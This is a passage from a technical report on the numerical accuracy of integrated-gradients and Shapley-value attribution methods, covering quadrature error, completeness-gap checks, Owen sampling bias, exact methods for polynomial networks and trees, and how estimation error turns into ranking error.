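The earlier function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, this time with baseline 0 and input 3, has gradient 1 on the first third of the path and 0 on the rest, so the exact attribution is $3\times\tfrac13=1$. The midpoint rule with ten points places three of them in the first third and gives 0.9. A hundred points give 0.99 and a thousand give 0.999. With $m$ points the error is exactly $1/m$, except when $m$ is divisible by 3, where it is zero. Ten times as many gradients therefore reduce the error by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of a hundred for a smooth integrand. Gauss-Legendre quadrature also loses its advantage, since with two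 points it gives 1.5, the same as the midpoint rule.

A jump of size $J$ adds an error of at most $|J|/(2m)$ under the midpoint and trapezoidal rules and $|J|/m$ under the left and right rules. If the absolute sizes of the jumps along the path sum to $V$, the error is at most $V/(2m)$ or $V/m$, respectively. A better rule can reduce the constant, but the error generally falls only as $1/m$.

Replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it, leaves the target unchanged, since Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that the integrated gradients of ReLU and max networks coincide with those of their softplus approximations. But a close approximation turns each jump in the gradient into a short, steep change, and the faster error rates apply only once the steps are shorter than that change.

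### Exact values for ReLU networks

Since the gradient is constant between jumps, finding the jumps is enough to integrate it exactly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm called ExactLine that finds them layer by layer. The input to each first-layer unit changes linearly along the path, so a simple formula gives the point where it crosses zero and the unit switches. ExactLine cuts the path at these points and repeats the calculation for the next layer within each piece. One gradient per piece, weighted by the length of the piece, then gives the exact integral. For $f$ above, this takes two gradients.

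Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine to measure the error of ordinary quadrature on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, with a black image as the baseline. The usual advice is to increase the number of steps until the attributions sum to approximately the change in output. With step counts chosen this way, the left rule had mean relative errors of 25%, 24% and 45% on the three networks.

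They also counted how many gradients each rule needed to come within 5% of the exact attributions and stay there for up to five more steps.

| Network | Exact | Left | Right | Trapezoidal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Big | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

The averages for the approximate rules leave out images that needed more than 1,000 steps, so they understate the average number of steps needed. The trapezoidal rule needed 17% to 39% fewer gradients than the left rule. A smaller constant in the error would explain a saving of that size, whereas an error shrinking as $1/m^2$ instead of $1/m$ would save much more. On some images the trapezoidal rule was less accurate than the left or right rule.

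These were small piecewise-linear networks from 2019, so the percentages may not hold for other models. ExactLine doesn't work for transformers because their attention and layer normalisation are not piecewise linear.

### What the completeness gap measures

The check that failed on those networks uses the completeness gap. By the chain rule, the feature gradients at any point on the path, each multiplied by $x_i-x'_i$, add up to the slope of the output along the path. Adding up the estimates therefore applies the quadrature rule to that slope:

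$$\sum_i\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i-\bigl[F(x)-F(x')\bigr]=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{dF}{d\alpha}(\alpha_k)-\int_0^1\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove this for the right rule in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, and conclude that the gap is a suitable stand-in for quadrature error. Their theorem concerns the error in integrating the total slope, and this error is the sum of the features' errors. If one attribution is too high and another too low, their errors cancel in that sum, so the theorem is consistent with the errors of 24% to 45% found in attributions that had passed the check.

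The cancellation can be complete. Take

$$F(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_1^2x_2-x_1x_2^2$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. On the path, the two partial derivatives are $1+\alpha^2$ and $-\alpha^2$, so the exact attributions are $4/3$ and $-1/3$. The derivatives add up to 1 everywhere, which means that every rule has a gap of zero with any number of points. The left rule with one gradient gives $(1, 0)$. It misses feature 2 entirely and still passes the check.

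Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, show that such cancellation could be large in image classifiers. They split the path where the output first reaches 90% of its total change, so the attributions from the rest of the path add up to only 10% of the change. Yet on 2,500 photographs from the standard ImageNet collection, the absolute values of these later attributions added up to about 2.5 times those from the first part for Inception-v3, and 1.8 times for ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Large positive and negative attributions nearly cancelled, so errors in them could cancel too. Miglani and colleagues suggest also looking at attributions from the first part alone, which they found less noisy, but these measure a different quantity and do not make the estimate of the full integral more accurate.

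The gap can't exceed the sum of the absolute errors, so a large gap proves that some attributions are wrong. But errors can cancel, so the gap can be small even when attributions are wrong. Increasing the number of steps until the gap first falls below 5% favours step counts at which the errors happen to cancel. Requiring the gap to be below 5% at several consecutive step counts reduces this risk.

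Some estimators force the gap to zero. *IG-Lens* (2026) credits each step on the path with the observed change in output rather than a gradient estimate, so the credits add up to the total change for any number of steps. This works for dividing a transformer's output among its layers because each layer has its own segment of the path. It does not work for input features, which all change at once, because the output change over a step does not determine each feature's share.

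### How many steps larger models need

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) measured the gap for InceptionV3 on about 40,000 ImageNet images. With evenly spaced points, the average gap was 71% of the output change at 16 steps, 37% at 32, 17% at 64 and 6.6% at 128, which is still above the usual 5% standard.

Many transformers use smooth activation functions, so the higher-order rules should be more accurate with enough steps. But their gradients can still change over very short stretches of the path, so the number of steps needed has to be found by experiment. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine step counts between 100 and 1,500 on language models. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the gap changed little beyond about 500 steps. Qwen converged more slowly and less regularly, so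 the experiments used 1,000 steps for it.

The right number of steps also varies between inputs to the same model. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues, in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, found this by measuring the gap on a language model, and they recommend choosing the number separately for each input. *XU-RS* (2026) varied the number by baseline, using 512 points for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradients, whereas using 2,048 points for every baseline would have taken 262,144. Finding out how much accuracy was lost would require running the larger calculation.

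Some current work uses far fewer steps. *LIG* (2026), which traces how information flows within the layers of the language model BERT, typically uses the right rule with 32 steps. With the same number of gradients, the midpoint rule would remove the right rule's leading error term if the integrand is smooth.

Gap measurements show when the total has settled, but not when the individual contributions have. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) also tracked individual contributions on an image classifier, using their values at 512 steps as the reference. The gap was already below 1% of the output change at 8 steps, and at 64 steps the errors in individual contributions were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution. These contributions belong to paths through the network's units, not to input features, but the results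 show that a few dozen steps are enough for some models.

### Repeated runs and changed grids

Averaging repeated runs doesn't reduce quadrature error, because the model, path and points are fixed and every run gives the same attributions. In the running example, averaging a thousand runs with one midpoint leaves the same error as one run, while a single run with a thousand midpoints would bring feature 1 within 0.0000002 of its target.

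Drawing the points at random makes results vary between runs, and it removes the bias only if the points can fall anywhere on the path. *IGU-LoRA* (2026), which uses integrated gradients to score a network's weights, draws its interior points from a fixed grid. Its proof therefore separately bounds the sampling error, which shrinks with more draws, and the error of the trapezoidal rule on that grid, which remains no matter how many draws are averaged.

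A better check is to change the grid and compare the attributions feature by feature. If the gradient is smooth, doubling the number of midpoints divides the error by about four, so the remaining error is about a third of the change. In the running example, going from one midpoint to two changes feature 1's attribution from 0.5 to 0.625. A third of this change is 0.042, which is the remaining error. The trapezoidal rule is convenient for this check because the finer grid includes all the old points.

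This comparison also catches errors that cancel in the total. For $x_1+x_1^2x_2-x_1x_2^2$, one left-rule step gives $(1, 0)$ and two give $(1.125, -0.125)$, even though the gap is zero both times. For ReLU networks, the change in the attributions measures the remaining error less reliably, because the error can vary irregularly as the points shift relative to the kinks. Two coarse grids can also miss the same narrow change in the gradient.

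### Spacing the points unevenly

It makes sense to use shorter steps where the gradient changes quickly along the path. For a step of length $h$ starting at $\alpha$, the left rule's error is about $\tfrac12 |g_i'(\alpha)|h^2$. Swain and Singhi's method, RiemannOpt, places the points to minimise the sum of $\tfrac12|g'(\alpha)|h^2$, with $|g'|$ averaged over all features. The best step length is then inversely proportional to the square root of $|g'|$.

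To estimate $|g'|$, they computed gradients at 128 points for each of 200 images, then used the resulting points for every other image. This works because the estimated curves are similar across images. For integrated gradients on InceptionV3, the gradient changes fastest near $\alpha=0.1$, which they attribute to the darkened image becoming bright enough for the model to recognise. The table shows the average completeness gap as a share of the output change.

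| | 16 points | 32 points | 64 points | 128 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 70.8% | 37.4% | 16.6% | 6.6% |
| RiemannOpt | 40.4% | 22.3% | 12.3% | 6.5% |

The gain is large with few points but disappears by 128. One likely reason is that RiemannOpt minimises a sum of absolute values, while in the actual error, positive and negative terms along the path can cancel. With equal steps, the left rule's errors where the gradient rises cancel those where it falls, leaving only the difference between the gradient's values at the two ends of the path. The cancellation is incomplete if the steps are short where the gradient rises and long where it falls.

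RiemannOpt helped more with Blur IG, which replaces the straight path with one that gradually sharpens a blurred image. On that path, 16 optimised points matched the gap of 64 evenly spaced ones. The two paths define different attributions, so a smaller gap for Blur IG does not make it a better estimate of ordinary integrated gradients.

Other schemes choose points based on the model's output instead of its gradient. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) divides the path into intervals and uses shorter steps where the predicted probability changes sharply. This is a natural way to reduce the gap, but it can neglect regions where the output is flat and individual gradients still vary. The results of Miglani and colleagues suggest that such regions contribute heavily to the attributions. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also concentrates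 points where the output changes, to estimate a variant of integrated gradients that focuses on this region. It reports that this placement has only a minor effect on ordinary integrated gradients.

### Models with exact integrals

For a few kinds of model, one can calculate the integral exactly without thousands of gradients. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, show that a single gradient is enough for a ReLU network without bias terms, the constants that networks usually add at each layer, provided that the baseline is zero. Scaling the input by a positive factor then scales the input of every unit by the same factor, so no unit switches anywhere between the baseline and the input. The gradient is constant along the path, and

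$$\mathrm{IG}_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

If scaling the input by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^k$, the same formula holds with a factor of $1/k$. For $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$, $k$ is 3 and the gradient is $(2,1)$, so the attributions are $2/3$ and $1/3$. The formula fails for $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$ because the constants make the ReLU switch off partway along the path.

For polynomial models, finitely many gradients can give exact integrated gradients from any baseline. Feng, Yang and colleagues propose APEX, which uses a graph neural network, a model whose inputs are nodes connected by links, such as the atoms of a molecule. It replaces ReLU with $z+\theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is learned. Each layer at most doubles the degree of the polynomial, so after $L$ layers the gradient has degree at most $2^L-1$, and $2^{L-1}$ Gauss-Legendre points integrate it exactly. Their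 four-layer network needs eight points, and in their test the gap fell to the level of rounding error once they used eight.

The polynomial network was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart by under one percentage point on four datasets and slightly more accurate on the fifth. Exact integration did not noticeably improve the explanations. Feng, Yang and colleagues also ran ordinary numerical integrated gradients on the same polynomial models. They tested how well each method had picked out the important nodes by masking nodes and measuring the change in the prediction, and the results were nearly identical. The benefit of the exact method is that a small, known number of gradients is guaranteed to give the exact integral. The guarantee covers the model's score before the final softmax, and the number of gradients needed grows quickly with depth, reaching 512 for ten layers.

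Tree ensembles are the opposite case, because gradient quadrature fails on them completely. A tree's output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Hentschel (2026), in *TreeIG*, treats each jump in the output as a slope concentrated at one point. Integrating this slope gives the size of the jump, which goes to the feature whose threshold the path has just crossed. A threshold $c$ on feature $j$ lies at

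$$\alpha=\frac{c-x'_j}{x_j-x'_j},$$

so the algorithm can read the crossings directly from the trees and add up the jumps for each feature.

Estimating the slopes numerically works badly by comparison. Hentschel tried this for boosted trees on house-price data, using small finite differences. The median gap was 100% of the output change at 20 points, 445% at 200 and 86% at 1,000. If a difference crosses no threshold, the estimated slope is zero, and if it crosses one, the rule applies a huge slope to the whole step.

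TreeIG's gap is always zero because the jumps add up to the total change, so its accuracy depends on crediting the right features. A second version of the algorithm, which needs only the model's outputs, looks for jumps between neighbouring points on a grid, then moves one feature at a time to find out which is responsible. The total is correct on any grid, but the split between features can be wrong if two crossings fall between neighbouring points.

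TreeIG lets researchers compare a neural network and a tree ensemble using integrated gradients for both, instead of Shapley values for the trees. In one of Hentschel's simulations, 200 boosted trees learned a smooth two-feature function, and their attributions correlated at 0.99 with the function's exact integrated gradients.

Exact attributions for trees can still be fragile. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if $x_1\ge0.3$ and $x_2\ge0.6$, and 0 otherwise. Along the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the output jumps when $x_2$ reaches 0.6, so feature 2 gets all the credit. If the threshold for $x_1$ were 0.61, feature 1 would get all the credit. The Shapley value is one half for each feature in both cases.

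If both thresholds were 0.6, the path would cross them at the same moment, and the integral would not determine how to split the jump. Such ties are common when yes-or-no features have a baseline of 0, although Hentschel considers them rare in practice. If the trees split these features at 0.5, every feature that changes from 0 to 1 crosses its threshold at the midpoint of the path, and the attributions depend on the convention for breaking ties.

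## Methods that combine sampling with quadrature

Owen's formula expresses the Shapley value as an integral over an inclusion probability $q$, where the integrand is an average over random subsets. Approximating the integral by quadrature and the average by sampling gives an estimate with both quadrature bias and sampling noise, unless the method is designed to avoid one of them.

### Owen sampling

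Okhrati and Lipani's method, Owen sampling, places $Q$ inclusion probabilities on a grid from 0 to 1. At each grid point $q$, it draws $M$ random subsets, including each feature independently with probability $q$. For each subset, it finds each feature's marginal contribution by switching the feature on if absent and off if present. A feature's average contribution estimates the integrand at $q$, and a quadrature rule combines these averages over the grid.

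Each subset takes $n+1$ model evaluations, one for the subset itself and one for each switched feature. A random order in permutation sampling also takes $n+1$ evaluations and gives one contribution per feature, so we can compare the two methods using as many subsets as orders.

Okhrati and Lipani compared Owen sampling with permutation sampling on a neural network that predicts credit card defaults from 15 features, few enough to calculate the exact Shapley values. Over 50 predictions, with 2,000 subsets or orders each, Owen sampling had a 43% lower mean squared error than permutation sampling. A variant that also uses the complement of every subset had a 78% lower error.

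The running example, $F=x_1^2x_2+0.2x_2$, shows why a grid helps. Feature 1 contributes 1 if feature 2 is present, which has probability $q$, and 0 otherwise. If $q$ is drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, the contribution is 1 half the time, so its variance is 1/4. A fixed grid removes the 1/12 that comes from differences between values of $q$. The remaining 1/6 is the average of $q(1-q)$, the variance at a given $q$.

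### The bias from the grid

The grid also introduces a bias. Feature 1's integrand is $q$, and its Shapley value is 1/2. A left rule with $Q$ points averages $0, 1/Q, \dots, (Q-1)/Q$, so however many subsets we draw at each point, the estimate converges to

$$\frac{Q-1}{2Q}.$$

| Grid points | Subsets per point | Total subsets | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | −0.05 | 0.091 |
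| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | −0.05 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | −0.0005 | 0.009 |

Adding quadrature points reduces both the bias and the noise, because the noise averages out across the grid. Sampling a hundred times as many subsets at the same ten points does not change the bias. Increasing $Q$ alone is therefore enough for the method to converge to the exact values, although Okhrati and Lipani state that both $Q$ and $M$ must increase. They used two subsets per point throughout, but one would be enough.

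The choice of grid points and divisor also affects the estimate. The pseudocode in their paper sums over $Q+1$ points, from 0 to 1 inclusive, but divides by $Q$, so for feature 1 it converges to $(Q+1)/(2Q)$ instead of the correct 1/2. *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values* (Pollmann and Staudacher, 2026) reports that the released code instead averages over $Q$ evenly spaced points, including both ends. That average is exactly 1/2 for feature 1 because the errors on the two halves of a linear integrand cancel.

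They prove that this version is also biased, using a value function that equals 1 when at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each Shapley value is 1/3. A feature contributes 1 when exactly one of the other two is present, which has probability $2q(1-q)$. On the grid 0, 1/2, 1, the integrand equals 0, 1/2 and 0, so the plain average is 1/6, half the correct value.

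The plain average gives the two ends of the grid too much weight. With 11 points it rises to 0.3, while the trapezoidal rule, which gives the ends half weight, reaches 0.33. Pollmann and Staudacher only assume that the trapezoidal version is biased, and this example confirms it. Simpson's rule, with weights proportional to 1, 4, 2, 4, …, 4, 1, gives exactly 1/3 because it integrates quadratic functions exactly.

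Owen sampling also loses the guarantee that the estimates add up to the total. With the three-point grid, the estimates in this example add up to 1/2 on average instead of 1. Chen and colleagues describe a repair that splits the completeness gap equally among the features, which never moves the estimates further from the Shapley values in Euclidean distance. Here it adds 1/6 to each estimate on average and removes all the bias, but only because the bias is the same for all three features. If the biases differ, the repair removes their average and leaves the differences between them, which can affect how the features rank.

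### Removing the bias without losing the benefit

Drawing $q$ uniformly at random makes the estimate unbiased. Each contribution then has the same distribution as in a random order, so each feature's variance is the same as in permutation sampling and the grid's advantage is lost. Pollmann and Staudacher prove that drawing a subset size uniformly from 0 to $n$, and then a random subset of that size, gives the same estimator. They present this as importance sampling, which draws some subsets more often than others and reweights the results. Here the sampling probabilities match the Shapley weights, so the reweighting factor is 1.

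A better alternative is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and draw one random $q$ from each. Every value of $q$ remains possible, so the estimate is unbiased, and the even coverage keeps the variance low. For feature 1 in the running example, 20 intervals give a standard deviation of 0.091, the same as the ten-point grid with two subsets per point.

We can also stratify by subset size directly, drawing the same number of subsets of each size and averaging the contributions at each size separately. As with stratified random orders, this removes all the noise in the running example. Fixing $q$ controls size only loosely, since a subset drawn with $q=1/2$ from 20 features can easily have 7 or 13 members. Pollmann and Staudacher use this to argue that stratifying by size never has higher variance than fixing $q$, provided the number of samples per size stays close to its expected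 value.

They tested the methods on two standard games with 50 and 100 players and on three models with 8 to 13 features: boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest. At equal numbers of evaluations, with errors averaged over 250 runs for the larger games, the methods ranked the same in all five cases. Stratifying by size had the lowest mean squared error, Owen sampling and the interval method came next with about equal errors, and drawing $q$ at random was clearly worse. The biased method was therefore more accurate than drawing $q$ at random, which is unbiased, but less accurate than stratifying by size, which is also unbiased.

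Stratifying by subset size takes at least $(n+1)^2$ evaluations to sample one subset of every size, or 121 for 10 features and 10,201 for 100. In the 100-player game, the method needed about 70,000 evaluations to give usable results, because in smaller samples at least one player had no sampled contribution at some subset size.

Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, combine a grid with stratification by subset size. They use 11 evenly spaced points for up to 20 features and 21 points for more, and integrate with Simpson's rule. The two endpoints need no sampling, because the other features are all absent at one and all present at the other. The method divides a total of $5n$ subsets among the remaining points in proportion to $q(1-q)$. At each point, it spreads its draws across subset sizes using weights related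 to leverage scores, so that they don't all fall near the most likely size, and reweights the results to correct for this.

With 10 features, the budget is 50 subsets, or about eight for each middle grid point. There are ten possible subset sizes, so no point's sample can include every size. Simpson's rule is exact only for polynomials up to degree 3, so the grid may introduce bias when many features interact. Liu, Parilina and Zhao report accurate results on three datasets, one with 121 features, in much less time than an exact calculation. Their value function is a model's predictive performance with a given set of features, so the attributions describe the model's overall accuracy, not a single prediction.

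### Why a small grid can be exact

For any model with $n$ features, however nonlinear, there is a finite quadrature grid that introduces no bias. The integrand weights each marginal contribution by the probability of its subset, which is $q^s(1-q)^{n-1-s}$ for a subset of size $s$. Each weight is a polynomial in $q$ of degree $n-1$, so the integrand's degree is at most $n-1$. Gauss-Legendre quadrature with $m$ points is exact up to degree $2m-1$, so $\lceil n/2 \rceil$ points are enough, or 50 for a model with 100 features.

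Even fewer points suffice if each interaction involves only a few features. An interaction among $k$ features contributes a polynomial of degree $k-1$, so if none involves more than $k$ features, $k/2$ points (rounded up) are enough. In the three-feature example, the integrand equals 1/3 at both points, about 0.211 and 0.789, which is the correct average.

Owen sampling on such a grid is unbiased even with one subset per point, but it is still noisy. Removing the noise requires calculating the expected contribution at each point without sampling, which takes some knowledge of the model's structure.

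Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, do this for models in which the features' effects multiply. Suppose an insurance premium is a base price times a factor $u_j$ for each feature, with a factor of 1 for an absent feature. With a base price of 1, the value function is

$$v(S)=\prod_{j\in S}u_j .$$

At inclusion probability $q$, feature $j$'s expected factor is $1-q+qu_j$. The features enter independently, so the expected product is the product of the expected factors, and the Shapley value becomes

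$$\phi_i=(u_i-1)\int_0^1\prod_{j\ne i}(1-q+qu_j)\,dq .$$

With three features and factors of 2, 3 and 4, the exact attributions are 5.5, 8 and 9.5, which add up to $24-1=23$. One quadrature point at $q=1/2$ gives 5, 7.5 and 9, and two points give the exact values.

The products for different features at the same point differ in only one factor, so the algorithm can reuse most of the calculation across features. The number of operations grows in proportion to the number of features times the number of points. The algorithm adds logarithms because multiplying thousands of factors directly could produce numbers too large or too small for a computer to store.

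QuadraSHAP can also use fewer points if the user accepts a small error. Mohammadi and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks by a constant ratio with each additional point. The program can calculate this bound from the factors before it starts, and it needs fewer points when the factors are closer to 1. On a survival model with 396,065 features, the exact rule used 198,033 points and took about five minutes per explanation on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of up to $10^{-6}$ cut the time to 0.36 seconds.

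The guarantee covers only the quadrature error, not rounding or the error from using a finite set of reference inputs. The method also extends to weighted sums of products, with separate factors for present and absent features. This includes several kinds of regression and decision trees, but a general neural network cannot be written this way with a manageable number of products.

### Eight points for trees

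A decision tree fits this pattern because each leaf applies only when a series of conditions holds. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) write each leaf's part of the value function as a product with one factor for each distinct feature on the path to the leaf. If a path uses at most $d$ distinct features, the integrand has degree at most $d-1$, so $d/2$ points are enough, however many features the dataset has.

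Wettenstein and colleagues' implementation always uses eight points, which is exact for paths with up to 16 distinct features. They report that eight points are accurate to the limit of single-precision arithmetic, roughly seven decimal digits, even for very deep trees. For the Adult census and California housing data, this follows from the theorem because no path uses more than 14 distinct features. Some of those trees are 28 splits deep, but their paths often split on the same feature more than once.

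Beyond 16 features, the claim is empirical and applies to typical trees. A harder case is a leaf that applies only when 30 features are all present. Each feature's integrand is $q^{29}$ and its Shapley value is 1/30, or 0.033333, but eight-point quadrature gives 0.033318. This 0.05% error rarely matters in practice, but it is far above rounding error.

A fixed number of points makes the calculation regular enough to run efficiently on parallel hardware. Across 12 benchmarks with XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, the new method ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on CPUs, and 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as an existing GPU version. XGBoost's developers have merged the CPU version into the library.

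Quadrature-TreeSHAP computes the same values as the older path-dependent TreeSHAP, which handles an absent feature by following both branches, weighted by their shares of the training data. Its results can therefore be numerically precise without being close to Shapley values with a fixed baseline. QuadraSHAP computes those fixed-baseline values for trees, using the same kind of integral but with different factors.

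### Random points for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients needs no random subsets, but one can still draw the position on the path at random. Expected gradients also draws the baseline at random from a set of reference inputs, and averages

$$(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

over independent draws of the baseline $x'$ and the position $\alpha$. Since $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected result is the average of the integrated gradients over the reference inputs. The estimate is unbiased with any number of gradients, even one.

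GradientSHAP is the usual name for this procedure in explanation software. The version in Captum, a library for PyTorch models, can also add random noise to the input, in which case it estimates an average over nearby inputs. Despite the name, more samples do not generally bring GradientSHAP closer to the Shapley values, because it averages gradients of the model itself.

With one baseline, choosing positions along the path at random is a poor use of gradients. The table compares ways of using ten gradients to estimate the attribution of feature 1 in the running example, where the integrand is $2\alpha^2$.

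| Positions | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random points | 0 | 0.189 |
| One random point in each tenth of the path | 0 | 0.021 |
| Left rule | −0.097 | 0 |
| Midpoint rule | −0.0017 | 0 |

It would take gradients at 128,000 independent random points on the path to reduce the standard deviation to the error of the ten-point midpoint rule. Drawing one random point from each tenth of the path keeps the estimate unbiased and removes most of the noise, much as the interval method does for Owen sampling.

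The advantage of fixed points is smaller when the gradient jumps. For $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$ between 0 and 3, the estimate from ten midpoints is off by 0.1. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.45 with ten independent random points, and 0.14 with one random point in each tenth of the path. Evenly spread points are still better than independent ones, but randomizing their positions within the steps adds little error here, and repeated runs can then be used to estimate the standard error.

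Averaging over many baselines changes the comparison. Let $V_b$ be the variance of the exact attribution between baselines, and $V_\alpha$ the variance along the path, averaged over baselines. With $T$ gradients, drawing a new baseline and a new position every time gives a variance of

$$\frac{V_b+V_\alpha}{T}.$$

An $m$-point grid can cover only $T/m$ baselines, so its variance is $mV_b/T$, and it also has quadrature bias. The random scheme has lower variance when $V_\alpha<(m-1)V_b$. With a ten-point grid, that holds unless the variance along the path is at least nine times the variance between baselines.

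Expected gradients is therefore a reasonable choice when the reference set is large and varied. Spreading the positions along the path evenly over all the draws, instead of choosing each independently, would usually reduce its variance further. If the reference set has only 20 inputs, running a grid from each one removes the baseline noise.

### Attributions between the two targets

Some hybrid methods change both the quantity they estimate and how they calculate it. One is Shapley Integrated Gradients, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, which starts from random hybrid baselines. Its long-run averages for $x_1^2x_2$ lie exactly halfway between the Shapley values and the integrated gradients.

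Fading in several features together also gives attributions between the Shapley value and integrated gradients. This method puts the features in random order, divides the order into groups, and fades in one group at a time. Averaged over random orders, it gives the Shapley value when each group has one feature, and it gives integrated gradients when one group holds all the features. Group sizes in between give other attributions, which always add up to the change in output because each run follows a continuous path from baseline to input.

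For $x_1^2x_2x_3$ with every feature going from 0 to 1, feature 1 gets 4/9 on average if one randomly chosen feature changes first and the other two then increase together at the same rate. Its Shapley value is 1/3, and its integrated gradients attribution is 1/2. Changing features in larger groups takes fewer steps, but the group size becomes part of the definition of the attribution, so analysts who choose different sizes will get different answers however much they compute.

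### A benchmark across sampling methods

Chen and colleagues compared four families of Shapley estimators: random orders shared by all features, random orders drawn separately for each feature, KernelSHAP, and sampling based on Owen's integral. They also tested variants with complementary subsets and variants with adaptive sampling, which takes more draws for features whose contributions vary most. For each of three datasets, they explained one prediction of a boosted-tree model, using a fixed baseline. They computed the exact values with TreeSHAP and measured the estimators' error against them over 100 runs at each sample size.

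| Dataset | Features | Fastest to converge |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 10 | KernelSHAP with complementary subsets |
| NHANES (health survey) | 79 | KernelSHAP with complementary subsets |
| Blog feedback | 280 | separate random orders or Owen-type sampling for each feature, both adaptive |

Chen and colleagues suggest that adaptive sampling helps when many features have little or no effect, since a few draws are enough to estimate their attributions. To test this, they added 100 features with no effect to the diabetes data. This slowed convergence, but least for the adaptive methods. Adaptive sampling requires separate draws for each feature, however, so the features can no longer share model evaluations.

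For each family, Chen and colleagues compare only the variant with the lowest error at 100,000 subsets. A different variant could be best at a few hundred subsets. Some curves also start later than others because some methods need more subsets before they can produce an estimate for every feature.

Owen sampling is unbiased when it draws $q$ uniformly at random. The more common trapezoidal grid converges faster but can have a higher measured bias with few subsets. This matches the pattern in Pollmann and Staudacher's experiments. The survey makes the distinction only in the caption of its summary table, while its text and the table itself list Okhrati and Lipani's method as unbiased without qualification.

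The table's bias column also mixes two sources of error. It marks several versions of KernelSHAP as biased because they have to estimate how absent features depend on present ones. That error comes from estimating the value function, not from the regression. A fixed baseline removes it and leaves only KernelSHAP's small finite-sample bias.

With 100 runs, a bias smaller than about a tenth of a single run's standard deviation is hard to distinguish from zero, but it adds less than 1% to the mean squared error.

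## How estimation error becomes ranking error

Most of this report so far has used mean squared error to compare estimators. This is an estimation loss, which measures how far estimates are from their targets. Someone who reads only the ranking cares about a ranking loss, such as the chance that two features appear in the wrong order. An error of 0.1 cannot reverse two features whose values are 0.5 apart, but it can reverse two that are 0.05 apart, so an estimator can do well on one loss and badly on the other.

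### Measuring agreement between rankings

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks. If there are no ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s ranks in the two lists, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's tau is the number of feature pairs in the same order in both lists, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 0.6 means that 20% of the pairs are reversed. Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked features that the two lists have in common. The table gives both measures for four changes to a ranking of ten features.

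| Change | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Top-1 overlap | Top-3 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd swap | 0.988 | 0.956 | 0 | 1 |
| 3rd and 4th swap | 0.988 | 0.956 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 9th and 10th swap | 0.988 | 0.956 | 1 | 1 |
| 1st falls to 10th | 0.455 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.67 |

A swap at the top of the ranking changes rho and tau as much as a swap at the bottom, although readers usually care more about the top. Rho squares the rank differences, so it penalises a large drop in one feature's rank more heavily than tau does. Top-k overlap ignores the order within the top $k$ and the order below it. None of the three measures depends on the sizes of the attributions, so swapping two nearly tied features changes each measure as much as swapping two that are far apart.

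When many features have almost no effect, rank correlation over all features can be low even if runs agree on the important ones. Suppose two runs on 100 features rank the ten important features first and in the same order, but noise puts the other 90 in random order. Spearman's rho between the runs is then about 0.27 on average, and Kendall's tau about 0.19, while the top-10 overlap is 1.

### The chance that two features swap places

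Suppose feature $i$ has a higher true value than feature $j$, with a gap of $\delta=\phi_i-\phi_j$. An unbiased estimator ranks them wrongly when $\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j$ is negative. If one round of sampling gives contributions with variances $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$ and covariance $\gamma_{ij}$, the variance of their difference is

$$\sigma_{ij}^2=\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\gamma_{ij}.$$

Averaging $M$ independent rounds divides this variance by $M$. For large $M$ the difference is approximately normal, so

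$$P(\text{wrong order})\approx\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt M\,\delta}{\sigma_{ij}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Halving the gap quadruples the number of rounds needed for the same reliability.

In the running example, the Shapley values of features 1 and 2 are 0.5 and 0.7. One random order estimates them as either $(0,1.2)$ or $(1.0,0.2)$, so the estimated difference in favour of feature 2 is either 1.2 or −0.8. This difference has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1. The chance of ranking the features wrongly is therefore about 16% after averaging 25 orders and 2% after 100.

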